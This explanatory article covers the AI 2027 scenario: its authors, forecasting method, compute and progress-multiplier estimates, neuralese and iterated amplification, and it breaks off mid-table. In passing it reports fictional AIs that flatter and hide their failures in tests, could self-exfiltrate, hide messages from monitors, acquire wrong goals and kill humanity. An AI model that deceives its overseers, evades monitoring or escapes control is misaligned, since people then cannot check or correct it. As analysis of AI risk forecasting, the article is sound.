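# AI 2027: the AI Futures Project's superintelligence scenario and its race and slowdown endings

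## What is AI 2027, and what did its authors say it was for?

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about the near future of artificial intelligence, which its authors offer as a forecast. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published it online on 3 April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that speed up AI research and then take over most of it. Around the end of 2027 the company reaches superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using a system that OpenBrain's own safety researchers distrust. In one ending the company races on, and in 2030 the AIs kill humanity. In the other it slows down, and a small committee ends up controlling a superintelligence that has the goals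 its makers intended.

In the PDF edition of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predict that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. They note that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all forecast human-level AI within five years. They say hardly anyone had tried to describe a plausible path through such a development, and they wanted to fill that gap.

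### The terms of the story

The AIs in the story are neural networks, like the ones behind today's chatbots. A network consists mostly of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these numbers. A company first runs the network over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights until it predicts the next word well. For example, given "Pleased to meet", it should produce "you". Further training teaches it to respond to instructions. In reinforcement learning, which OpenBrain uses increasingly, the network attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the results, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The trained weights are stored in one very large file, so whoever copies the file has the model.

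Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, or floating point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. AI 2027 puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that of its successor, GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much.

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps on its own, for instance by browsing the web or writing and running code, whereas a plain chatbot answers one message at a time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, use the term for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reserves "superintelligence" for AIs *much* better than the best humans at those tasks.

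Alignment is the work of getting a model to have the goals its developer intended. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, sets out those goals in a model specification, or Spec, which combines broad aims such as "assist the user" with a long list of specific dos and don'ts. Real companies have similar documents, such as Anthropic's constitution. Writing the Spec is easier than getting a model to adopt it. Training rewards behaviour, and nobody can yet inspect a network to tell whether it has adopted the rules or only learned to act as if it had. AI 2027 says developers "can't check to see whether or not it worked", and much of the plot depends on this.

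### The authors and the forecast of 2021

*AI 2027* lists five authors on its title page. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen did AI safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, specialised in AI chips. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, these four wrote the content. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to rewrite it in an engaging style.

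Lifland told Daniel Filan (2026), in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined about six months later. Alexander spent far less time on the project than the others, but he rewrote several whole drafts, including the last, and Lifland thinks this probably made him a very large contributor to its success.

Much of the case for taking the authors seriously rests on an earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it imagined the years 2022 to 2026. He expected companies to turn language models into chatbots, training runs to cost hundreds of millions of dollars by 2023, and the United States and China to fight over chips. He predicted that by 2025 bigger models would have gone out of fashion, and engineers would instead let models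 run for longer before answering, in what he called bureaucracies, where work passes between several model calls. Reasoning models and AI agents came to work in a similar way. For 2026 he predicted that AI assistants would finally be useful.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch announcement on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes of Kokotajlo's earlier essay, *What 2026 looks like*, that "He got it all right", then qualifies this in the next line. The essay puts the chip battle in 2024, but the US restricted chip exports in late 2022. An AI matched people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. He also expected AI-driven propaganda to split the internet into separate territories, including a "Christian Coalition" with its own email client and payment processor, and nothing like that happened. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in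 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo, who conceded the propaganda miss and agreed that he had overestimated how fast the industry could build chip factories. He was right about agents, but he thought companies would get there by training language models on games, when in fact they used mathematics, coding and web research problems.

Kokotajlo told Collier how much this record should count for: "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He added that AI 2027 covers less calendar time than the 2021 essay but more technological transitions, which ought to make it harder to get right. His best predictions in 2021 were about what engineers would build next, and his worst were about how politics, media and heavy industry would respond. (Kokotajlo rejects any general charge that he expects too much of the physical world, and notes that he underestimated how many people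 would use chatbots.) AI 2027 depends on both kinds of prediction, and from 2027 onwards it depends heavily on the second, with governments making deals and robots building factories. The record is also limited to one essay by one forecaster, and people went back to check it partly because it had turned out well.

### How they wrote it

The method carried over from 2021. The authors wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times according to the PDF edition. In 2021, Kokotajlo had explained that he worked forwards because most storytellers know their ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future and aren't arranged to prove a point. The authors write that they weren't aiming at any particular ending.

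More than 100 people commented on drafts of AI 2027, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. Those who agreed to be named include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current methods. The authors also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, four-hour games in which 8 to 14 players act out the arrival of AGI. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have played, as have congressional staffers and journalists. Players always launch cyberattacks, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have ended in world war. The AI Futures Project says the exercise starts in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just automated coding and China has already stolen the model's weights. The games therefore provide some evidence about what companies and governments might do from that point, but not about whether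 the world will reach it.

Alongside the story, the authors published five research supplements, on compute, timelines (when AI will automate coding), takeoff (how fast superintelligence follows), the goals AIs might have, and security. Lifland told Filan that the supplements influenced the story to different degrees. The compute numbers went more or less straight into it. For the AIs' goals, the team listed several hypotheses and wrote in the one that seemed most likely. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when changing the story's dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff work affected the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise these two supplements mainly explain reasoning the authors had already done. An error in the timelines model is therefore a weaker objection to the story than it looks, and the model also gives the story less independent support than a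 reader might expect from its equations.

The authors wrote the race ending first because it was where their guesses led. They then went back to the branch point and wrote the slowdown ending to show, as they explain in the foreword, how much better the same situation could turn out. This took several attempts. Lifland said the team tried for a while to write a version in which humanity would survive even if alignment needed much more than two or three months of extra work, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. In the published version, OpenBrain gets only a few months, and its people cannot be confident that their fixes have worked, though by luck they have. Lifland told Filan that the team also wrote two endings partly because a single one would have made them look surer of it than they were.

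### What they said it was for

"Our goal is predictive accuracy," the authors write in the foreword. They say claims about the future are often too vague to be useful, so they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, even though this meant describing one of many possible futures. They call the task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They still think it is worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a conflict over Taiwan.

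They also wanted people to challenge the scenario, and offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, describe putting a lot of effort into "concrete, falsifiable predictions" so that people could check them afterwards. They regard everything up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because there they mostly extended existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. They thought events in 2027 could plausibly move up to about five times slower or faster than in the scenario. A good score for 2025 and 2026 would show that they can extend trends, but it would be much weaker evidence that they are right about what AIs do once AIs run the research.

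*AI 2027* had aims besides accuracy. Lifland told Filan that a scenario is a good way to reach a wide audience because it feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument. Alexander hoped it would make a three-to-five-year timeline "feel plausible", or at least get people to argue about specifics. Kokotajlo (2025), in a forum post also titled *AI 2027*, hoped the story would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare". Wanting to reach readers is legitimate, but it will sometimes lead a writer to choose different details than accuracy alone would.

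The authors say they are not advocating either ending. They write in the foreword that AI 2027 "is not a recommendation or exhortation", and they headed a box at the branch point "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". In it they explain that they wrote the slowdown branch by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, given everything that had already gone wrong by October 2027. They endorse the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but they do not endorse many of the other choices in either branch. They promised separate policy proposals and published them in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call "a recommendation, *not* a prediction".

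### Why 2027, if they expected it later?

The year in the title has caused more confusion than anything else about the project, and the cause is a point of statistics. A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen can spread 100 percentage points of belief over the possible years. The mode is the single year with the most points. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives even odds that the thing has happened. Here is an invented example for the arrival of AGI:

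| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 22% | 30% |
| 2028 | 17% | 47% |
| 2029 | 12% | 59% |
| 2030 | 9% | 68% |
| 2031–2035 | 17% | 85% |
| After 2035, or never | 15% | – |

The mode is 2027, since no other year has as much as 22%. The running total first passes 50% in 2029, so that is the median. AGI could arrive decades from now but cannot arrive in the past, and this long tail of later dates makes the median later without moving the peak. This imaginary forecaster could therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still think AGI probably won't arrive by the end of it.

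When work on AI 2027 began, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. By February 2025 it had moved to 2028, and at publication Lifland's median was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Alexander, who subtitled his announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", explained that the authors kept the 2027 date because it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely and would have been "annoying to change". He suggested that readers think of AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there was roughly a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

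On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword, saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Some newspapers nevertheless compared the old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. As the table shows, that comparison would make a forecaster who changed none of the numbers appear to have moved from 2027 to 2029. The authors' views did also change, at first towards later dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that they had moved back towards 2027.

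### Does the detail mislead?

Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of AI 2027 had felt to her like science fiction, and that many readers had asked why they should trust a sci-fi story. A detailed story can be unlikely to come true in full even when each step is likely. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely provided the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty steps it is about 1%. Every added detail can only lower the figure. Yet people often find a vivid, specific account likelier than a bare one, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A critic can fairly say that AI 2027 benefits from this error, since its authors chose the format partly for how real it feels.

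Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that a fully fleshed-out story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, and said he sees such stories as a complement to ordinary probability forecasts. He argues that writing one tests whether the pieces fit together. A forecaster can give a 10% chance of an AI takeover without saying who does what, or in which order, but someone who has to write out those details may find that each step makes sense after all, or may find plot holes they can't fix. Writing also raises new questions. Kokotajlo says he began to wonder in 2021 what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings only because his story had reached the point where people would be asking them. And two people who disagree about "fast takeoff" in the abstract may find, once each has told a story, that they meant different things by it.

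Lifland explained to Filan why a scenario built only from the most likely events would be misleading. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. An author who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will write three years without one, even though the chance of at least one in 36 months is about two in three. The authors therefore included some unlikely events, and Lifland thinks they should probably have included more.

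These are better reasons to write scenarios than to believe one. The writers learn from the drafts that turn out not to make sense, but readers see only the final version. Coherence is also weak evidence that a scenario is right, because many incompatible scenarios can each be coherent. In 2021, Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce a forecast from the same year that was equally detailed and more accurate. That would show which forecaster did better, but a critic may reasonably think that no forecast that detailed deserves much confidence. The prizes for rival scenarios are a better remedy, since readers who can compare several detailed scenarios are less likely to assume that one of them is what will happen.

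Some details of the story could change without weakening its main argument. AI 2027 has the AIs kill people with a biological weapon, but Lifland regards the outcome as overdetermined once misaligned AIs run everything, so the main claim doesn't depend on the weapon. He put the particular goals the AIs have in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%, but other goals would also support the argument. It matters more whether people can read the AIs' reasoning. In the story the AIs come to think in strings of numbers that humans cannot follow, and the authors concede that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Without the replaceable details, the argument has perhaps five steps: AI automates AI research soon, the automation speeds progress up enormously, the resulting AIs have the wrong goals, people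 fail to establish this in time, and competition keeps people from stopping. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%, and it falls to 3% if each has a 50% chance.

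## What happens in the story before 2027?

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that many people try but few rely on. Companies advertise them as personal assistants. A user can tell one to order a burrito or add up the month's expenses in a spreadsheet, and it asks for confirmation before it buys anything. The agents often get tasks wrong, and people post the funniest failures online. The AI Futures Project forecast that they would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. OpenAI's agent Operator had scored 38%, and a skilled person who isn't an expert scores about 70%.

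Agents that write software do better than those that order food, and they matter far more to the plot because much of AI research is programming. They take instructions through a workplace chat program, much as an employee would, and make substantial changes to a codebase on their own, sometimes saving hours or days of work. Other agents search the web for half an hour to answer a single question. The best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month, and many companies use them despite their mistakes.

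### OpenBrain and its models

In late 2025, OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world. AI 2027 uses this fictional company to avoid singling out a real one, and puts its competitors three to nine months behind. Fibre cables connect OpenBrain's campuses across the United States so well that they can work almost as one site. The company has spent $100 billion on them so far. They draw 2 gigawatts of power and can do the work of 2.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that the scenario uses as its unit of computing power.

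More chips allow larger training runs. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, gives these dates and sizes:

| Model | Training period | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mid-2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10²⁷ | 50 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 200 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 1,000 |

The figure for Agent-1 can be reconstructed from Dean's assumptions that the world has the equivalent of 18 million H100s during those eight months, that OpenBrain uses 9% of them, and that it devotes 40% of its share to training. That leaves about 650,000 chips for training. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice achieves perhaps 30% of that. Over eight months, or about 2.1 × 10⁷ seconds, they would do roughly 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Dean considers the forecasts of chip production and ownership uncertain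 but informed, and describes how a company divides its chips as a best guess.

The authors would now change OpenBrain's clear lead, among other details. Lifland told Filan that when work on the story began in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and the team assumed the leader would stay ahead. By publication the race looked closer, but adding rivals would have required changes throughout the text. Lifland now expects a close race. He thinks this could make companies more reckless, since they don't trust each other, but it would also let several of them check one another's power.

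### Why OpenBrain automates AI research first

OpenBrain trains Agent-1 above all to help with AI research, because it wants to beat both its American competitors and DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese AI company. Each research task that AI automates speeds up development of the next model, which can then automate more. OpenBrain is only three to nine months ahead, so it could lose its lead if a competitor automates research first. By early 2026, several competing models match Agent-0, including one whose weights anyone can download, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1 to the public.

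Agent-1 is good at this work partly because OpenBrain chose its training tasks with research in mind. OpenBrain also has large codebases of its own to train on, and software can check much of the code Agent-1 writes. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expect real companies to automate AI research early for similar reasons. They were replying to Erdil and Barnett of the research group Epoch AI, who argue that research needs such a broad range of abilities that AI may automate it only after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that coding has been among the jobs most open to automation so far. That is good evidence about coding but weaker evidence about choosing which experiments to run, which they agree is harder to automate.

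Agent-1 knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified programming problems extremely quickly, but it fails at simple tasks that take many steps, such as beating a video game it hasn't seen before. AI 2027 compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management" and forecasts that it would match top experts given eight hours to work on a well-defined AI research engineering problem. Its programming training also makes it good at hacking, and it could give substantial help to a terrorist designing a biological weapon. OpenBrain assures the government that it has trained the model to refuse such requests. OpenBrain's safety researchers are less sure how deep this training goes, because Agent-1 often flatters them and, in a few staged tests, hides evidence that it has failed.

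### What the progress multiplier measures

By early 2026, Agent-1 has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. AI 2027 calls this a progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Algorithmic progress includes any change that gets more capability out of the same chips, from better training methods to changes as large as the move from game-playing programs to language models.

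Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier more exactly by imagining two versions of the leading company. One uses AI normally. The other can experiment on AIs and use them to generate training data, but it cannot have them design, write or choose experiments. Neither can add much compute. If the second company needs N weeks to make the progress that the first makes in one week, the multiplier is N.

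Those weeks include time spent waiting for experiments to run, so 1.5 is a bolder figure than it may seem. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, suggest that an AI that made many researchers 50% more productive might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, because the supply of chips would hold them back. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–24 had sped it up by 3% to 30%, and that an AI somewhat better at research engineering than Agent-1 would make it 5% to 60% faster than in 2024. The story's 50% is therefore towards the optimistic end of what its own supplement supports.

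The multiplier *m* is the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress. It doesn't apply to compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate. In the story, algorithms and compute each normally supply half of all AI progress, so total progress runs at (*m* + 1)/2 times its normal speed.

| Point in the story | Progress multiplier | Speed of total progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026, Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
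| End of 2026, latest Agent-1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| January 2027, Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027, Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Mid-2027, improved Agent-3 | 10 | 5.5 |

AI 2027 rounds the last two speeds to about 2 and 5. At a speed of 1.25, OpenBrain makes fifteen months of ordinary progress in a year. A competitor with no AI help would fall only three months further behind in that time, and OpenBrain's competitors do have AI help. Automating research therefore gives OpenBrain a modest advantage until the end of 2026.

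The even split between algorithms and compute is a simplification. Lifland raised the share for algorithms to 55% in May 2025, which only raises the result for a multiplier of 10 from 5.5 to 5.95. The simplification matters more if progress in algorithms depends on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which today's chatbots use. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. If this is right (and the evidence is partly extrapolated), much of the apparent progress in algorithms depended on companies buying more chips. Researchers working ten times faster would not get ten times as much of it, and (*m* + 1)/2 would be too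 high.

Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated this kind of objection. They reply that models have kept getting much better with a fixed amount of compute, though they concede that some of the improvement comes from training small models on the output of larger ones.

### Why a high multiplier can run out

A progress multiplier measures how fast a company makes progress, but not how far it can go before improvements become hard to find. AI 2027 illustrates this with the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4. If that cost has been halving every year and AI raises the multiplier to 100, it will halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run out of improvements after five to ten more years, the AIs will run out after 18 to 37 days. By then the cost will have halved five to ten times, making training between 32 and about 1,000 times cheaper. A multiplier of 1,000 would only bring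 the company to the same limit sooner.

The authors' first timelines model wrongly assumed that an AI that doubled research speed would make progress twice as fast as before. Lifland explained to Filan that the multiplier compares a company with the AI to the same company without it at a single moment. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so a company with a multiplier of 2 may be moving less than twice as fast as it did a few years earlier. In Lifland's extreme case, an AI has a multiplier of a million but the algorithms are already almost perfect, so progress is very slow, even though the same AI would speed up today's research enormously. "Normal speed" in the formula (*m* + 1)/2 likewise means the speed without AI at that moment, which may itself be falling.

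A programming error also inflated the early speed-ups. In an example from Lifland and Jurkovic, the speed-up multiplier starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when there is a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply. Halfway there, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the program computed 3.06. The error moved their median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, in large part because it predicted smaller speed-ups from AI before that point.

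### China pools its research

In mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. Its supply has doubled in a year to the equivalent of 3 million H100s. Just over half of the increase comes from Huawei chips, which are about three years behind the best ones made in Taiwan, and most of the rest comes from smuggling. DeepCent does impressive work with limited compute, but its models are about six months behind OpenBrain's.

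China's General Secretary has long preferred manufacturing to software. Hawks in the Communist Party now persuade him to commit fully to AI, and he begins to nationalise the country's AI research. At first the companies share only ideas. By the end of the year they are sharing model weights and dividing tasks between their data centres, and the best researchers will eventually join a collective led by DeepCent. The state creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and secure housing for the researchers. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go there. The zone soon has enough power for what would be the largest single cluster in the world, but getting enough chips to use that power will take at least another year.

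Pooling gives DeepCent far more compute even though China's share of the world total stays flat. The collective soon has nearly half of China's 12%, or about 6% of the world's AI compute. Dean estimates that OpenBrain has an average of 14% while it trains Agent-2. DeepCent still has less than half as much as OpenBrain, but it no longer competes with other Chinese companies for a small supply.

Pooling resources does less to improve China's algorithms. OpenBrain has the better models, so it also gets more help from AI in improving the next ones, and DeepCent falls further behind. Stealing Agent-1's weights would be a quicker way to catch up, and would let China do research nearly 50% faster. Chinese intelligence agencies think they can copy the multi-terabyte file, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They could take Agent-1 now or wait for a better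 model and risk OpenBrain's defences improving first. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Meanwhile, some Communist Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, which makes the chips that America depends on.

### The end of 2026

Late in 2026, as competitors seem to be catching up again, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini. It costs a tenth as much as Agent-1, and customers can adapt it more easily to their own work. AI has begun to take some jobs, and the Department of Defense starts contracting with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain has $35 billion in revenue that year and spends $40 billion on compute, so it still needs investors' money. Inside the company, the latest version of Agent-1 has doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, and Agent-2 is well into training.

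Up to this point, AI 2027 could mostly extend existing trends. Dean, for instance, assumed that chips would keep getting about 1.35 times as efficient each year. Extending trends becomes much harder in 2027, partly because of the multiplier. When total progress runs at 1.25 times its normal speed, ignoring AI's contribution would make a one-year forecast wrong by about three months. At 5.5 times, the forecast depends mainly on the multiplier, which nobody has a long record of measuring. The AI Futures Project later judged that reality was moving about 70% to 90% as fast as the story.

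AI 2027 bases some events before 2027 on judgments about what a government would do under pressure, rather than on trends. For example, the authors had no past data from which to predict that China would merge its AI companies or build a computing zone at Tianwan. Much of the politics of 2027 rests on similar judgments.

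## How does the story get from automated coding to superintelligence in one year?

OpenBrain builds Agent-2, its model for early 2027, to keep learning while in use. Every day the company updates the model's weights with data that the previous day's version generated. Agent-2 practises on video games, coding problems and research tasks. It also learns from recordings of long pieces of work, which OpenBrain pays people to make. The AI Futures Project estimates that this pay comes to about $4 billion a year, enough for 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour.

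Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at research engineering (designing and implementing experiments). It is weaker at research taste (deciding what to study next, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them), where it ranks at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. Each researcher now manages a team of AI agents, and OpenBrain's progress multiplier rises to 3. The safety team finds that an escaped Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, though the tests don't show whether it would try. OpenBrain uses the model only internally.

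By March, thousands of Agent-2 copies have helped OpenBrain find two better ways for a model to think and learn. The company builds both into Agent-3.

### Neuralese

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it passes information through a stack of layers in order. It can use what each layer computed for earlier tokens, but it can carry a result from the late layers back to the early ones only by writing a token and reading it. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the model has layers, the model has to write down intermediate results, which is why reasoning models produce a long "chain of thought" before they answer.

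A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys only log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits, about as much as a single number in the 16-bit format that engineers often use for training. Between its layers, the model passes a vector, or list, of several thousand such numbers. Neuralese means feeding that vector straight back into the early layers without first turning it into a token. A vector of 5,000 16-bit numbers can hold 80,000 bits, about 4,800 times as much as a token. The AI Futures Project more cautiously suggests over 1,000 times. Both figures describe capacity, and a network might use only a small part of it.

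AI 2027 compares today's models to a person with short-term memory loss, who can solve a hard problem only by constantly taking notes. Agent-3 can remember without notes. Its long-term memory consists of vectors instead of text, and many copies can share one memory if they work for the same company or do the same kind of job.

Researchers at Meta had published an implementation of neuralese in 2024. But when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, the AI Futures Project knew of no leading company that used it in its best models, and guessed that it made training too inefficient. A model that trains on existing text can practise predicting every word of "This is an example" at the same time, because the correct earlier words are already there. With neuralese, the input for each word would also include a vector that the model can't compute until it has processed the previous word, so it would have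 to go through the sentence one word at a time, leaving much of the chips' capacity idle. Companies could limit neuralese to post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to carry out tasks, but in 2025 that was a small part of training. The AI Futures Project expected post-training to grow and the techniques to improve, so that neuralese would be worth the lost efficiency by April 2027.

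The story would still work without this particular technique. Companies might instead train models to think in compact artificial languages, or reward chains of thought that look good until the models learn to pass messages that seem harmless to anyone monitoring them. In each case, people would lose a fairly good way of finding out what a model is thinking.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

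The other breakthrough is a way for a model to learn from its own best work. Suppose, for illustration, that Agent-3 solves a certain kind of programming problem on 10% of its attempts. OpenBrain has it try each problem 20 times, and automated tests pick out any solution that works. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds on 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of the problems. This step is called amplification because OpenBrain uses more computing power to get better answers from the same model. It can also let the model think for longer, give it tools or have it consult other copies.

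The next step is distillation, in which OpenBrain trains the model on the successful attempts until it solves perhaps half of these problems on the first try. The improved model takes no more compute to run than the old one. If OpenBrain gives it 20 attempts at each problem in a harder set, it will solve some that the old model almost never could, and those solutions become the training data for the next cycle.

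DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go in a similar way, by searching through possible moves and then training its network on what the search found. Simple versions had worked for years on mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. In the story, models have become good enough at judging work that the method can be used on tasks without a clear right answer, such as writing a research report. Assuming that models can judge such work is bolder than assuming the technique works. If the judge can't tell good work from work that merely looks good, each cycle will train the model to produce more of both, which is part of how Agent-4 ends up with the wrong goals.

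### Why so many coders speed up research so little

Agent-3 is a superhuman coder. OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 200,000 copies, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. (That is four copies per coder, though a footnote in the PDF edition gives roughly eight.) Without them, the company would have had fewer than 2,000 researchers. Yet the progress multiplier rises only from 3 to 4.

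Kokotajlo and Lifland explain this by dividing research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. They assume a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. If coding had taken half their time, doing it instantly would make them only twice as fast.

The authors arrive at more than a doubling because they think fast coding would also let a company use its chips better. Their estimates are:

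| Change | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Giving the most important project all the chips it can use | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Catching bugs early and stopping failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that all the copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

The first row needs explanation. A company normally divides its chips among several teams, so that some teams' experiments can run while others are writing code. If a team with a fifth of the chips got all of them, it might work only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would often sit idle while it prepared the next experiment. With almost instant coding, it could start each experiment as soon as the last one ended, and might work five times as fast.

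The estimates multiply to give a speed-up of 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5, which they describe as "just a guess", and the story uses 4.

To go much faster, OpenBrain needs AIs that choose better experiments, so it learns more from the same chips. This skill, called research taste, is harder to train than coding because it can take months to find out whether a research direction was good, and there is far less data on such choices. OpenBrain therefore has Agent-3 build tasks to train its own weak skills. In one kind of task, a thousand copies of Agent-3 get a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research challenges, and they score higher for more impressive results.

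The takeoff forecast treats research taste as so important partly because of a survey. Its authors asked eight friends who were working or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than average. The median answer was 6.25 times faster overall, and 3.25 times from better taste alone. The forecast relies on these numbers repeatedly, even though they are only eight people's guesses about a hypothetical company.

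### From Agent-3 to Agent-4

By June, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and the multiplier has reached 10, so the company makes almost a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. It uses a quarter of its compute for experiments. The best human researchers still contribute taste and planning, and research would slow by half without any humans. But when these researchers suggest an idea, the AIs often reply with a report showing they tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. In August, OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10.

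Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy running at human speed is already better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, so they experience about a year every week. OpenBrain's research also moves about 50 times as fast as it would with only human staff, which means the copies make about as much progress in that week as the human staff would have made in a year. Their advantages in number and skill only make up for having a week's worth of computing power for a year's worth of experiments.

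Between March and September, the amount of labour (copies multiplied by speed) grows only 2.5 times, from 6 million to 15 million, while the AI R&D progress multiplier rises from 4 to 50. Most of the acceleration in the story therefore comes from better research decisions, the part for which AI 2027 has the least evidence.

Agent-4 also learns more efficiently than earlier models. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. Agent-4 needs around 4,000 times as many to learn the same skills, and 4 × 10²⁸ to gain the equivalent of ten human lifetimes of knowledge. The AI Futures Project has OpenBrain complete this training in about three weeks on a large part of 100 million H100s. That seems to be a mistake, because the story's August figures imply that OpenBrain has about 17 million. At the efficiency the project assumes, training would take around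 ten weeks even on all of them. Correcting this would delay Agent-4 by a couple of months without changing the rest of the argument.

### How the authors estimated the dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path to superintelligence into four milestones. The first is the superhuman coder. The second is the superhuman AI researcher, which can do everything the best human AI researcher does, faster and more cheaply. The third is the superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human at AI research. The fourth is superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

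| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Median forecast (80% range) | Years to the next milestone with human researchers only | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
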